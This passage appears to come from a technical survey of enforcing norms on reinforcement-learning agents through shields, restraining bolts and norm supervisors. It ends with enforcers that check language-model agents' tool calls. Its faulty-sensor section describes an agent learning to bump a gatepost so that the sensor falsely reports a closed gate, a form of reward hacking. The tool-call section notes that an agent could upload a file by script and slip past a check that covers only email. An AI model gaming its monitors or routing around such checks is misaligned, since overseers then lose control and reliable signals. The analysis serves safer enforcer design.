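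Relaxing the order allows violations whose benefits outweigh their fines, which is what the critics of reward objected to. But the designer now sets the trade-off between norms explicitly through b, instead of leaving it to whatever rewards the task happens to give.

### Pac-Man under six sets of norms

Tables and convex hulls are practical only in small environments, so the 2026 paper combines the bolt with neural networks and tests two common algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the entries of the Q-table, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, limiting how much it can change in one update. In both cases, the network receives the state of each norm's automaton along with 83 features of the game.

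The game is *Pac-Man* in a maze of 5 by 18 cells, with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that move at random. The player earns 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for winning, and loses 1 point for every step. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game ends and the player loses 500 points. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for a while, earning 200 points for each. The highest possible score is 1,795.

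Neufeld and colleagues built six sets of norms from four parts:

- *vegan*: do not eat ghosts;
- a permission to eat the blue ghost, which leaves only the orange one forbidden;
- *hungry*: eat a ghost before your score reaches 100;
- *penalty*: if you eat a ghost, stand still for a turn.

*Hungry* is an achievement obligation that conflicts with *vegan*, and *penalty* is a contrary-to-duty obligation. When the two conflict, *hungry* has priority.

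The environment was too large for the fines to be computed, so a program searched for them. It ran 100 trials for each set of norms, with fines between 50 and 5,000 points. In each trial, five agents trained under the same fines and then played 1,000 games each, and the program scored the results with b = 10. The best fine for *vegan* on its own was 1,637 points, about eight times what a ghost is worth. In the merchant's game, the search found different fines than the 2025 algorithm did, but they led to the same policy. Such a search has no guarantee like Theorem 4, because it samples only some of the possible fines and the networks may not find the optimal policy.

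For the final evaluation, 20 agents trained with the chosen fines each played 10,000 games. Each cell of the table gives the DQN result first and the PPO result second. The first row shows how often agents without a bolt did what the norms forbid.

| Norms | *Hungry* violations per game | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.65 / 0.73 | 3.71 / 3.64 | 84% / 85% | 1,490 / 1,498 |
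| *vegan* | – | 0.009 / 0.005 | 93% / 89% | 869 / 839 |
| *vegan*, blue ghost permitted | – | 0.053 / 0.024 | 90% / 88% | 1,214 / 963 |
| *hungry* | 0.12 / 0.06 | – | 82% / 83% | 1,438 / 1,441 |
| *hungry* and *vegan* | 0.41 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 1.03 | 18% / 82% | 44 / 909 |
| *hungry* and *vegan*, blue ghost permitted | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.21 / 0.40 | 89% / 86% | 1,223 / 1,194 |
| *hungry*, *vegan* and *penalty* | 0.12 / 0.03 | 0.86 / 1.10 | 77% / 90% | 856 / 1,030 |

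With *vegan* alone, agents ate a ghost in fewer than one game in a hundred, compared with nearly four ghosts per game without a bolt. The lower scores mostly reflect the points that the norm prevents agents from earning. The permission to eat the blue ghost also worked as intended with DQN agents, which ate it 1.9 times per game, slightly more often than agents without norms. PPO agents ate it only 0.7 times per game, probably because the input features made it hard for them to tell the ghosts apart.

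When *hungry* and *vegan* conflict, the best possible result is exactly one ghost per game. PPO averaged 1.03, and it ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games. DQN never broke the *penalty* norm, and PPO broke it an average of 0.003 times per game.

DQN failed under *hungry* and *vegan*. It missed the deadline in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%, so in about half of its games it did neither, and the score must have stayed below 100. The violation formula for an achievement obligation becomes true only when the deadline arrives, so a Pac-Man that never scores 100 points incurs no fine for not eating a ghost. This explains the average score of 44. The fines may have contributed to the failure, since the program had searched for them with PPO and DQN reused them.

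Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game. With *vegan* alone, these agents ate 0.0009 ghosts per game, fewer than agents given the features. With the blue ghost permitted, they ate the orange one 0.10 times per game, about twice as often as DQN agents with the features, because both ghosts turn pale when edible. With *hungry* alone, they missed the deadline in 14% of games and won only 65%. Training failed for the norm sets that combine *hungry* and *vegan*. The fine for missing the deadline comes long after the chance to eat a ghost, and the agents could not learn the connection while they were also fined for eating one.

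All of these bolts allow violations only where the norms provide for them, through an exception, a ranking or a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026), a diploma thesis at TU Wien, proposes a bolt that treats norms as products of human values and allows a violation whenever those values justify it. The ban on entering the neighbour's field would then need no written exception for emergencies, but somebody would have to specify which values the ban serves.

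## Which kinds of norm can be enforced

A shield, a bolt and a norm supervisor can each keep the farm robot out of the neighbour's field. They differ in how they handle norms that require something to happen, allow exceptions, or apply only after a violation. A shield can enforce a norm only if there is a last moment at which some action still prevents the violation. A bolt needs only a moment at which the violation is certain, so that it can apply the penalty. A norm supervisor uses a logic of obligations to work out which actions are permitted, based only on the present state.

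### Duties with and without a deadline

Prohibitions and maintenance obligations are safety properties, so an ordinary shield can enforce them whenever the agent can comply. It can also enforce achievement obligations with a deadline if the abstraction includes a clock. Suppose the farm robot must check the fence by step 100. If the fence is three steps away at step 97, the shield allows only moves towards it, but until then the robot can deliver feed as it likes. The clock multiplies the number of game states by up to 100. If a tractor could block the way to the fence indefinitely, no shield could enforce the obligation.

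Now suppose the robot must keep checking the fence for as long as it operates (□◇check), with no deadline for any single check. It can still go to the fence after another hour of deliveries, so no single delay makes a violation unavoidable. A shield that blocks only actions that make a violation unavoidable would therefore let the robot deliver feed forever without checking the fence.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why liveness is difficult for shields. A violation appears only over an infinite run, whereas a shield has to decide after a finite one. Liveness also does not fit the idea of minimal interference. A safety property has a largest set of behaviour that the shield can allow, namely everything that stays in the winning region, but the fence norm has no such set. A shield could allow delays of up to ten hours, or eleven, or twelve, interfering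 less each time, but with no limit the robot need never check the fence.

### Keeping a goal reachable, or making the agent pursue it

A shield can at least prevent the agent from making its goal impossible. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses a fragment of LTL in which every specification has the form "if the environment keeps to these assumptions, the system provides these guarantees". Both sides can include goals that must recur forever. The shield keeps the agent in the winning region, which is the set of states from which the system can go on meeting its goals. If the farm has a ditch that the robot cannot climb out of, the shield stops the robot from driving into it, because the robot could never check the fence again. But the robot can still put off checking the fence forever.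 Georgescu and colleagues state that liveness always remains achievable under their shield but that the shield does not enforce it.

Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. These rules are compatible only if high water and methane never occur together. When both do occur, a program pauses the agent and weakens that assumption to fit the new facts. If no shield exists for the result, the program weakens the rules as well. In this case it limited the duty to pump to times without methane. The researchers also wanted high water always to clear eventually. For this they had to assume that methane-free periods of at least two steps keep recurring, since otherwise the methane could keep the pump off forever.

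Over ten training runs, agents with the repairable shield complied in every evaluation, while agents whose shield kept the original rules complied in none. But complying here means following the repaired rules. Narrowing an engineering requirement this way is reasonable when the original has become impossible to meet. If the rule is a norm, though, the program is narrowing a duty that an authority imposed, and the authority might want to approve the change first.

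Anand and colleagues go further and steer the agent towards the goal. Their shield covers all omega-regular properties, a class that includes everything LTL can express. It works on an agent that has finished training and that chooses its actions with certain probabilities. From the graph of possible transitions, an algorithm computes three kinds of restriction:

- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
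- It may take a "co-live" action only finitely many times.
- If it keeps returning to a place where a "live group" of actions is available, it must keep taking actions from that group.

The shield removes unsafe actions and makes a co-live action less likely each time the agent takes it. For a live group, it counts the visits on which the agent could have taken an action in the group but didn't, and raises the group's probability as that count grows.

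Suppose the farm robot regularly comes to a fork, where its policy chooses deliveries with probability 0.95 and the fence with probability 0.05. After n visits without a turn towards the fence, the shield adds γn to the 0.05, where γ is now an enforcement parameter and not the discount factor. It then rescales both numbers so that they sum to 1:

probability of the fence = (0.05 + γn) / (1 + γn)

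At γ = 0.1, this is about 0.68 after 20 missed visits. The shield also drops any action whose probability has fallen to a threshold, say 0.1. The probability of a delivery reaches 0.1 after 85 missed visits, so the robot has to turn towards the fence on the next visit. At γ = 1, it does so after 9 missed visits.

Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded agent satisfies the property on infinite runs. But if the robot's working day ends after 50 visits to the fork, it may never have gone to the fence, even though the shield worked as designed. A larger γ makes this less likely, in effect setting a deadline that the farmer never stated. A farmer with a deadline in mind can write it down and use an ordinary shield, so liveness shields are most useful for duties that have no natural deadline.

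The experimental evidence comes mainly from small environments. Anand and colleagues ran a robot for 100,000 steps on each of 383 random grids, with sides of 5 to 13 cells. The shielded robot visited its target region much more often than a robot whose policy they had only made more random, while earning a similar average reward. They could not compare their shield with the most similar existing ones, because those tools were not available. They also applied their shield to a simulated lunar lander that had learned to touch down safely anywhere, so that it would land on the pad.

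Because restraining bolts use LTLf, a bolt can reward or penalize the robot at the end of the day, depending on whether the robot has checked the fence. If the robot runs indefinitely, there is no end point at which the bolt can apply the penalty.

### Do not enter, but if you enter, leave at once

The farmer tells the robot not to enter the neighbour's field and, if it does enter, to leave at once. The second instruction is a contrary-to-duty obligation. As formulas, the two rules are

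□¬in and □(in → ○¬in)

and they give these verdicts on three possible runs:

| Run | □¬in | □(in → ○¬in) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never enters | true | true |
| It enters and leaves at the next step | false | true |
| It enters and stays all afternoon | false | false |

The farmer would rank the runs in this order. But, as with the merchant's norms on avoiding danger and handing over its goods, "both rules hold" is true of exactly the same runs as the first rule alone. "At least one rule holds" is true of the same runs as the second rule alone, so by that standard, entering and leaving is no worse than staying out.

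When the robot enters the field, the automaton for the first rule moves to *broken* and stays there, whether the robot leaves at once or remains all afternoon. A shield built from this automaton then has no winning region left to protect and no basis for choosing between actions.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove both equivalences for contrary-to-duty obligations in general, under mild conditions. They call a run fully compliant if it violates no norm, and weakly compliant if, for each norm it violates, it fulfils a corresponding contrary-to-duty obligation. A formula for full compliance makes the contrary-to-duty obligation redundant, and a formula for weak compliance makes the original norm redundant. They accept weak compliance in some legal cases, where someone who breaches a rule can make up for it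 by paying compensation. But it gives the wrong result for the gentle murder, because it would permit killing as long as the killer is gentle.

They also prove that no LTL operator can express "p is obligatory when q" and be true of exactly the runs that comply. The negation of an obligation is a permission, and every run complies with a permission because nobody can violate one. A run that complies with the obligation would therefore have to satisfy both the obligation's formula and its negation. This matters less for enforcement, because a shield or a bolt needs only a formula that identifies the compliant runs.

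A longer formula does not remove the difficulty with contrary-to-duty obligations, because any formula is either true or false of each run and so cannot rank three runs. The same applies to formulas in LDLf, which Neufeld and colleagues suggest as a possible way forward because it can express weak compliance naturally.

A designer can get closer by adding a label, *forced*, that is true when the robot had no way of staying out:

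□(in → forced) ∧ □(in → ○¬in)

This formula permits entry only when it is unavoidable, and requires the robot to leave at once after any entry. Whether entry is unavoidable depends on what the robot could have done, not only on what it did, so someone has to work this out, which could be done by solving a safety game. If the robot makes an avoidable entry, for example by mistake early in training, the formula becomes permanently false, and leaving at once cannot change that.

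A bolt can handle both formulas if it keeps them separate and attaches a different reward or fine to each. The original bolt can do this with two rewards given at the end of the day. A robot that stays out earns both, one that enters and leaves at once earns only the second, and one that stays all afternoon earns neither. The normative bolt uses two fines, as in the merchant's game, and its automata reset after each violation so that the fines can repeat. Suppose the robot is fined 5 for every step in the field and 20 for every failure to leave. If it enters and leaves at once, its fine is 5. If it stays for three steps, its fines total 3 × 5 + 2 × 20 = 55. The fines keep growing while it stays, so it still has a reason to leave after it has broken both rules.

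Two shields in sequence could have a similar effect. One would keep the robot out of the field while that is possible, and the other would force it to leave once it is inside. The designer would have to decide the order and make sure there is always a way out.

In the 2022 paper, Neufeld and colleagues tried the two single-formula versions on the merchant's norms. Under full compliance, the merchant could not leave its home area because every way out led through danger. Under weak compliance, it went through both dangerous areas, though it could have avoided one, and handed over its goods. With a norm supervisor, the merchant behaved as intended, giving up its goods in the first area and going round the second. The shielding software was still under development, so they chose the best path under each formula by hand. The comparison therefore shows what the formulas permit but does not test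 a working shield.

### A supervisor that reasons about obligations

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes the norm supervisor, which dates from 2021, as an external module that translates the agent's current state and its norms into defeasible deontic logic at every step. The logic has three kinds of rule: strict rules, which have no exceptions; defeasible rules, which hold unless another rule or contrary evidence overrides them; and defeaters, which block a conclusion without establishing the opposite one.

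Neufeld's example is a traffic regulation with four parts:

- A car must not proceed at a red light.
- It may turn right at a red light if this is safe.
- Turning right counts as proceeding.
- Moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe.

The last two are constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. Suppose the light is red and a right turn would take the car within half a metre of a cyclist. The turn counts as proceeding, which is banned, and as unsafe, so the permission to turn right does not lift the ban. If the road is clear, the permission acts as a defeater and blocks the ban on turning right, but driving straight on is still forbidden. The theorem prover SPINdle draws these conclusions, the supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

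When every action is forbidden, the supervisor counts how many applicable rules each action conflicts with and allows only the actions with the fewest conflicts. This is how it enforces contrary-to-duty obligations. When the farm robot is inside the neighbour's field, it breaks the first rule whatever it does, but leaving satisfies the second, so the supervisor allows only "leave".

Shields and bolts can also cover exceptions and constitutive norms if someone writes them into the formulas or the labelling function. Neufeld and colleagues automated this translation with an algorithm that runs the theorem prover on every combination of labels and lists those that violate a norm. The algorithm runs only once, before training, but 20 labels give more than a million combinations. It also mistranslated some norms about actions because it had labels only for states. It translated "do not cut down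 a tree" as a ban on moving from a state with a tree to a state with cut wood, which also stops a merchant next to a tree from walking to wood that was already there. Bolts that use action labels do not have this problem.

The supervisor's main weakness is that its logic cannot represent time. It cannot enforce the gate rule if its only facts are that the robot is at the exit and is trying to leave. A designer could add the gate automaton's state to the facts, and a rule that forbids leaving while the automaton is in *owing*. The automaton would then track the past, and the logic would handle exceptions and priorities.

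But the supervisor would still not look ahead. Suppose a self-driving car plans a route along a one-way street that ends at a private road. The supervisor allows the car to enter the one-way street because doing so breaks no rule. At the end of the street, the car can only enter the private road or reverse illegally, so the supervisor has to allow one of the two violations. A shield for the same rules would have blocked the turn into the street, if its abstraction included the map.

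The results on *Pac-Man* show the same weakness. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested the supervisor with the ban on eating ghosts. Violations were rare, and all occurred when no compliant action was left. In a smaller maze, however, an agent trained without the norm won far fewer games and scored far fewer points once the supervisor was on, because its strategy relied on actions it could no longer take.

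### Counting violations

Neufeld used the supervisor during training so that the agent could plan around its norms. The agent keeps a separate Q-table for compliance, which records a penalty whenever the agent takes a forbidden action. In one version, the agent ranks actions by this table first and uses the game's rewards only to break ties. The size of the penalty then makes no difference, because −1 and −1,000 rank the actions in the same order. Agents supervised both during and after training met fewer situations where they couldn't avoid a violation and played much better than agents supervised only after training.

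On its own, though, this kind of training failed on contrary-to-duty obligations. A merchant in a dangerous area was breaking a norm whatever it did, so it received the same penalty for fighting the bandits as for handing over its goods. The merchant chose to fight, which was more profitable.

A revision in 2024 solved this by counting violations. Fighting in a dangerous area breaks two norms, while handing over the goods breaks only one. The revised agent applies three criteria in order:

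1. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected non-compliant steps from now on, with later steps counting for less.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions that break the fewest norms at the present step.
3. Among these, it picks the one with the highest expected reward.

With this change, the merchant handed over its goods. On a map with four dangerous areas, it also entered one it could have avoided, because the detour led through two others.

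The first criterion counts the steps at which the agent breaks any norm, so one step that breaks five norms counts for less than two steps in quick succession that break one norm each. Unless the designer adds weights, it also treats all norms equally, so stepping on a flower bed and running someone over each count as one violation.

### Norms that conflict

In a direct conflict, one norm requires what another forbids at the same moment. The supervisor's logic resolves such conflicts by ranking the rules. Other conflicts develop over time, such as the merchant's conflict between reaching the market by sunset and avoiding danger. The supervisor's ranking does not help here, because the rules do not contradict each other at any single step. No shield can enforce both norms, so the designer has to drop or weaken one. The ordered normative bolt can instead rank them, as the previous section described.

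Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz proposed another method in 2018. They write norms in LTL, give each one a weight, and translate them into automata designed to resolve conflicts. A planner looks for the behaviour with the lowest weighted total of violations. As in Kasenberg's work on inferring norms, the size of a violation depends on how many steps would have to be deleted to remove it. This partly solves the problem of the neighbour's field without a second rule. If the robot leaves at once, only one step has to be deleted, but if it stays for an afternoon, every step of the afternoon does. The measure does not help with the gentle murder, which depends on how the killer acts rather than how long the killing takes.

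Neufeld notes that the method handles only direct conflicts between weighted obligations and prohibitions. It cannot naturally express constitutive norms or permissions that act as exceptions. The planner also needs the environment's transition probabilities.

Norms can also change after training, and Neufeld and colleagues point out that an agent that has learned its norms must then relearn its policy from scratch. A supervisor avoids this, but it does not plan. In 2025, Sebastian Adam and Thomas Eiter proposed a compromise that they call policy fixing. The trained policy stays in place, and when it leads to a violation, a planner computes an emergency plan that avoids further violations over a limited number of steps or keeps the penalty for them as low as possible. The planner uses answer-set programming, in which a solver searches for solutions that satisfy a list of logical rules. The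 planner can look further ahead than the supervisor, but a duty that falls due beyond its horizon does not affect the plan.

### Coverage by mechanism

| Kind of norm | Shield | Normative restraining bolt | Norm supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition or maintenance obligation | yes, if the agent is able to comply | yes, after successful training | yes, if the present state shows whether it applies |
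| Achievement obligation with a deadline | yes, with a clock in the abstraction | yes, but the fine comes only at the deadline | no, unless something else tracks the deadline |
| Recurring duty with no deadline | only liveness shields, on endless runs | only if the run ends | no |
| Permission as an exception | yes, written into the formula | yes, by refunding the fine | yes, directly |
| Constitutive norm | through the labels | through the labels | yes, directly |
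| Contrary-to-duty obligation | not with a single formula | yes, with separate fines | yes, by choosing the fewest violations |
| Conflict between norms | no, the designer has to weaken one | yes, with a ranking | only direct conflicts |

Experiments could change several of these entries. If two shields in sequence got the merchant through the first dangerous area and around the second, shields would cover that contrary-to-duty obligation as well. If a supervisor received automaton states as facts and enforced the gate rule, supervisors would cover some temporal norms. The weakest entry for bolts is deadlines. If Pac-Man agents that learn from images managed to eat exactly one ghost in time, the late fine would be less of a concern.

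## What the enforcer must know about the world

A shield can cover a situation the agent has never met, as long as the shield's abstraction includes it. Even if the water tank has never held more than 90 litres, the shield forbids opening the valve at 94. A bolt needs no abstraction, but the agent has to overflow the tank, perhaps repeatedly, before it learns from the fines to stop. Its Q-table has no useful entry for a level it has never reached.

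Shields and restraining bolts can both fail when the world changes. Suppose a plumber fits a wider inlet pipe that lets in up to 3 litres a second. The shield still allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, although three seconds of inflow can now raise the level to 102, more than the tank holds. Once the level rises faster than the abstraction allows, the shield stops blocking actions, as it would after a leak. An agent with a bolt also overflows the tank at first. It learns a lower limit from the fines if it is still training, but otherwise its behaviour doesn't change.

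How much a shield's designer must know about the world depends on the norm. Under the gate rule, the violation is the robot's own action, which it can always avoid by staying in the field, so even the crudest abstraction, in which anything can happen next, is enough. In the water tank, the violation depends on flows in the seconds after the agent's choice, so the shield cannot work without the flow rates. The designer therefore needs a less detailed model for norms about what the agent does than for norms about what results from it, unless refraining would break another norm.

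### Two correct enforcers and one faulty sensor

Shields and bolts both depend on the labelling function. A proof that a shield is correct applies to the sequence of labels, so it guarantees nothing about the gate if the label "close" is wrong.

Suppose a gatepost sensor supplies this label and misses 30% of closures. The formula, automaton, shield and bolt are all correct. The robot loses 20 points in missed deliveries each time it tries to close the gate, and the bolt makes compliance worth 25 points.

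With the shield, a missed closure leaves the automaton in *owing*, so "leave" stays blocked and the robot has to open and close the gate again. It needs 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts on average and loses about 29 points on them. It never leaves the gate open. If the sensor breaks completely, the robot is stuck in the field until somebody repairs the sensor.

With the bolt, an attempt earns the 25 points only 70% of the time. That is worth 17.5 points on average, less than the attempt costs, so the optimal policy is to drive off and leave the gate open every time. If p is the share of closures that the sensor misses, closing the gate is worthwhile only if

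(1 − p) × 25 > 20, that is, p < 0.2

The robot would still close the gate every time at a sensor error rate of 10%, but never at 30%. A larger reward would keep it closing the gate at higher error rates, but the authority would have to know the sensor's error rate to choose that reward.

The opposite error, a "close" label when the gate is still open, is more dangerous with a shield. The automaton moves to *clear*, "leave" becomes available, and the robot drives off. If such errors are random, either enforcer fails only when the sensor does. But suppose bumping the gatepost triggers the sensor and carries a penalty of only 2 points. A robot with a bolt will learn to bump the post, because that earns the reward for a small penalty. A robot that learns under a shield can learn to do the same, since bumping the post is the quickest way to make "leave" available again.

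A true-or-false label also discards the uncertainty in a sensor's reading. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses logical rules to calculate the probability that an action is safe. If a camera system gives a 90% probability that the gate is shut, leaving carries a 10% risk, and the designer can decide whether that is acceptable. That figure is useful only if the gate is shut in nine out of ten such cases.

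### Risk relative to the safest action

When every action carries some risk, no shield of the original kind exists. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) replaced the game against the environment with probability calculations. They tested this on *Pac-Man* and a simulated warehouse with forklifts. To model the ghosts and the other forklifts, they counted how often each one made each move in small training layouts.

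For every action a, a program then computes val(a), the probability of a violation if the agent takes a and makes the safest possible choices afterwards. If v* is the lowest such value among the available actions, the shield allows a when

δ × val(a) ≤ v*

The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows every action.

Suppose δ = 0.5 and three actions carry risks of 2%, 3% and 5%. The shield allows anything up to twice the lowest risk, so it blocks only the third. But if the safest action carries a 30% risk, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 60%. And if one action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any, even one in a million. The formula is therefore most lenient in the most dangerous states. A designer can use a fixed limit instead, but then needs a fallback for states where no action meets it.

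The shield still guarantees that the agent always has at least one action, and that the lowest achievable risk is the same as without the shield, because it never removes the safest action. But it does not limit the total risk. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices, each of which the shield allows, can make a violation likely.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, demonstrate the problem with an example that is easy to move to the farm. The robot's route has three icy stretches beside a ditch, and on each it has a 10% chance of sliding in. It can drive around the first two but not the third. At the first stretch, the detour has a risk of 10%, all of it from the third stretch. Driving over the ice has a risk of

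0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

At δ = 0.5, the shield allows the robot to drive over the first stretch of ice, since half of 19% is less than 10%. The numbers are the same at the second stretch, so the shield allows the ice again. A robot that drives over all three stretches ends up in the ditch with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, nearly three times the lowest achievable risk.

Heck and colleagues also prove that, in general, a shield cannot both enforce a limit on the probability of violations and leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose that chance sends the robot to one of two fields each morning, with equal probability. Each field has a shortcut that always ends in the ditch, and the farmer accepts a 50% risk of that. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the fields stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in the ditch. The shield observes only the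 field the robot is in today. If it allows both shortcuts, the robot can exceed the limit, and if it blocks one, it interferes with a policy that was acceptable. The original shields could enforce their limit without interfering with acceptable policies only because that limit was zero.

Heck and colleagues' solution restricts the agent's freedom to keep risk within a set limit. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds blocked choices, provided that even the worst policy it would then allow stays within the limit. In one test, a simulated delivery drone crashed with probability 24% without a shield, and the limit was 20%. A shield that allowed only the safest actions prevented all crashes but permitted 21% of the drone's choices. A variant of Jansen and colleagues' shield permitted all of them and left the crash rate at 24%. The new shield permitted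 54%, with a crash rate of 16%. This method requires the exact transition probabilities, and they leave incomplete models to future work.

Jansen and colleagues' experiments show how much a shield can achieve without an overall limit. Their *Pac-Man* shield looked ten steps ahead. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
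|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. In the warehouse, a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

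### Computing only what comes next

A shield that covers every state in advance becomes impractical in large environments. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute the risks while the agent is moving. They tested this on a two-player version of *Snake* in which a snake can change direction only at crossings. While the agent's snake travels down a corridor, a program lists the positions both snakes could soon reach and computes the risk of each exit from the next crossing, so the shield has the results when the snake arrives. If the other snake turns in the meantime, the program can update them.

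Online shielding guarantees safety only for the steps it looks ahead, so the agent can still reach a place where every option is dangerous. Its computation time has no upper limit, so it suits only agents that can wait. It also needs a model of how the other snake chooses its turns. But it does not require knowing in advance which situations will arise, so it suits large or changing environments.

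With a look-ahead of 15 steps, the shielded snake lost no training games to collisions. It won 96 of 100 test games, while a snake trained without a shield won 54.

In a second experiment, Könighofer and colleagues trained snakes that earned points for risky attempts to cut off their opponent, then had each play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

| Training | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
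|---|---|---|
| no shield | 870 | 913 |
| strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| strict shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| lenient shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 741 | 925 |

The snakes that had trained with a shield also collided more often once it was off than snakes that had trained without one, even if they had been penalized for blocked actions. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that those penalties came too early, for moves that might lead to a collision several steps later. The unshielded snakes learned from the collisions themselves. If a sensor fails and an operator has to switch the shield off, an agent that relied on it may be more dangerous than one that never had it.

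### Rules that appear during operation

The farmer may close a field while the robot is at work. Computing a new shield takes time, and preparing one for every combination of closed fields is impractical, since 20 fields have more than a million combinations. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) prepare one shield for each possible rule, so 20 fields need 20 shields. When several rules apply, their dynamic shield allows an action only if the shields for all of those rules allow it.

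This combination can leave the robot with no allowed action. Suppose a one-way lane ends between two closed fields, and the robot can only turn left into one or right into the other. Each field's shield blocks the turn into that field, so together they block both. The program therefore searches backwards from such dead ends and blocks the actions that lead to them, in this case entering the lane. Corsi and colleagues prove that the result is as permissive as a shield computed from scratch for the same abstraction. The original guarantee still holds in full, with no probabilities and no limit on how far ahead it applies. But each rule has to be on the list before work begins.

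The new rule may also come too late. Corsi and colleagues' test case is a robot that explores unknown terrain and sees obstacles only when they are close, when it might be moving too fast to stop. Their shield therefore treats everything outside the sensors' range as an obstacle, which keeps the robot inside the area it can see. As the robot moves, the visible area changes, and the program computes a new shield. The robot switches to the new shield only if that shield can keep it safe from its current state. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot never hits an obstacle and always has an action available.

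In the experiments, the robot had no collisions, and adapting the shield was up to five times faster than computing a new one. The proof assumes that the obstacles don't move. If the farmer closes a field while the robot is in it, the robot is already in violation and needs a contrary-to-duty obligation to leave.

A shield can also keep its guarantee under other kinds of partial observation if it allows only actions that are safe in every state the observations cannot rule out. If the gate sensor's battery is flat, the shield must assume the gate may be open and block "leave". The less the sensors reveal, the more actions the shield has to block, until the robot can hardly do its job.

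### A model learned along the way

When the model is unknown, an agent can help build it. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work by Pranger and colleagues, who periodically correct a faulty model with data from operation and compute a new shield from it. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this while the agent learns its task. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities.

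The program counts the outcomes of each action and updates the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the agent can still avoid a violation over the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose probability is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

A count gives only an estimate of a probability, so two of the paper's three methods produce a range. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower end and allows it. Only the method based on Hoeffding's inequality, a statistical result, guarantees that the ranges contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, but it also needs the most data. At 95% confidence, the inequality gives a margin of about 14 percentage points after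 100 observations of an action, and about 1.4 points after 10,000. In the experiments, this method sometimes failed to produce estimates precise enough for the shield to use.

A cautious shield also tends to stay cautious. It blocks unfamiliar actions because their ranges are wide, so the agent never collects the data that would narrow those ranges. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent take a random action on 5% of steps, including actions that the shield would block. With this change, the original shields' guarantee no longer holds during training.

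How far the shield looks ahead mattered a great deal. In the *crossroads* environment, the agent chooses between two roads that each take 100 steps, and the more rewarding one is dangerous. In *gravity*, it visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in. The table shows how often the final policy led to an unsafe episode, averaged over 100 repetitions. These results use the paper's default estimator, which has no statistical guarantee.

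| Look-ahead | *Crossroads* | *Gravity* |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 40.1% | 99.2% |
| 6 steps | 40.1% | 47.1% |
| 25 steps | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| 75 steps | 40.1% | 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 125 steps | 0.0% | 2.7% |

In *crossroads*, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no better than having no shield. In a third environment, where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, the rate was about 8% at every look-ahead. The agent had found a mediocre route early, and the shield kept it on that route because the alternatives were less familiar.

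### Tool calls as events

Language-model agents pose the labelling problem in a different form. Such an agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to a program to send an email, change a file or run a command. An enforcer can sit between the model and the tools and check each call before it takes effect. Suppose the rule is that the agent must not send a file to an outside address until the user has approved it:

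(¬send U approve) ∨ □¬send

The second half covers runs in which the user never approves and the agent never sends. An automaton for this rule needs only three states: waiting, approved and broken. As with the gate, the violation is the agent's own action and the enforcer can always refuse the call, so it needs no model of how users or websites behave.

A call to the email tool contains the recipient's address, so a short program can label it "send" without a camera or an object detector. But an agent that can run commands may upload a file with a script instead of emailing it, and a labelling function that checks only the email tool will miss the upload. The designer could label every command that might reach the network as "send", though this would also block harmless downloads.

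The label "approve" is harder to assign because it depends on what the user meant. "Looks good, but wait for Anna" is not yet approval. If a second language model interprets such replies, its mistakes have the same effect as the faulty gate sensor's: it can delay the work by missing an approval or release the file by detecting one that wasn't given. Approval also applies to a particular file, so the enforcer needs a separate copy of the automaton for each file and must still recognise a file after the agent renames it.

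### Evidence that labels and models are good enough

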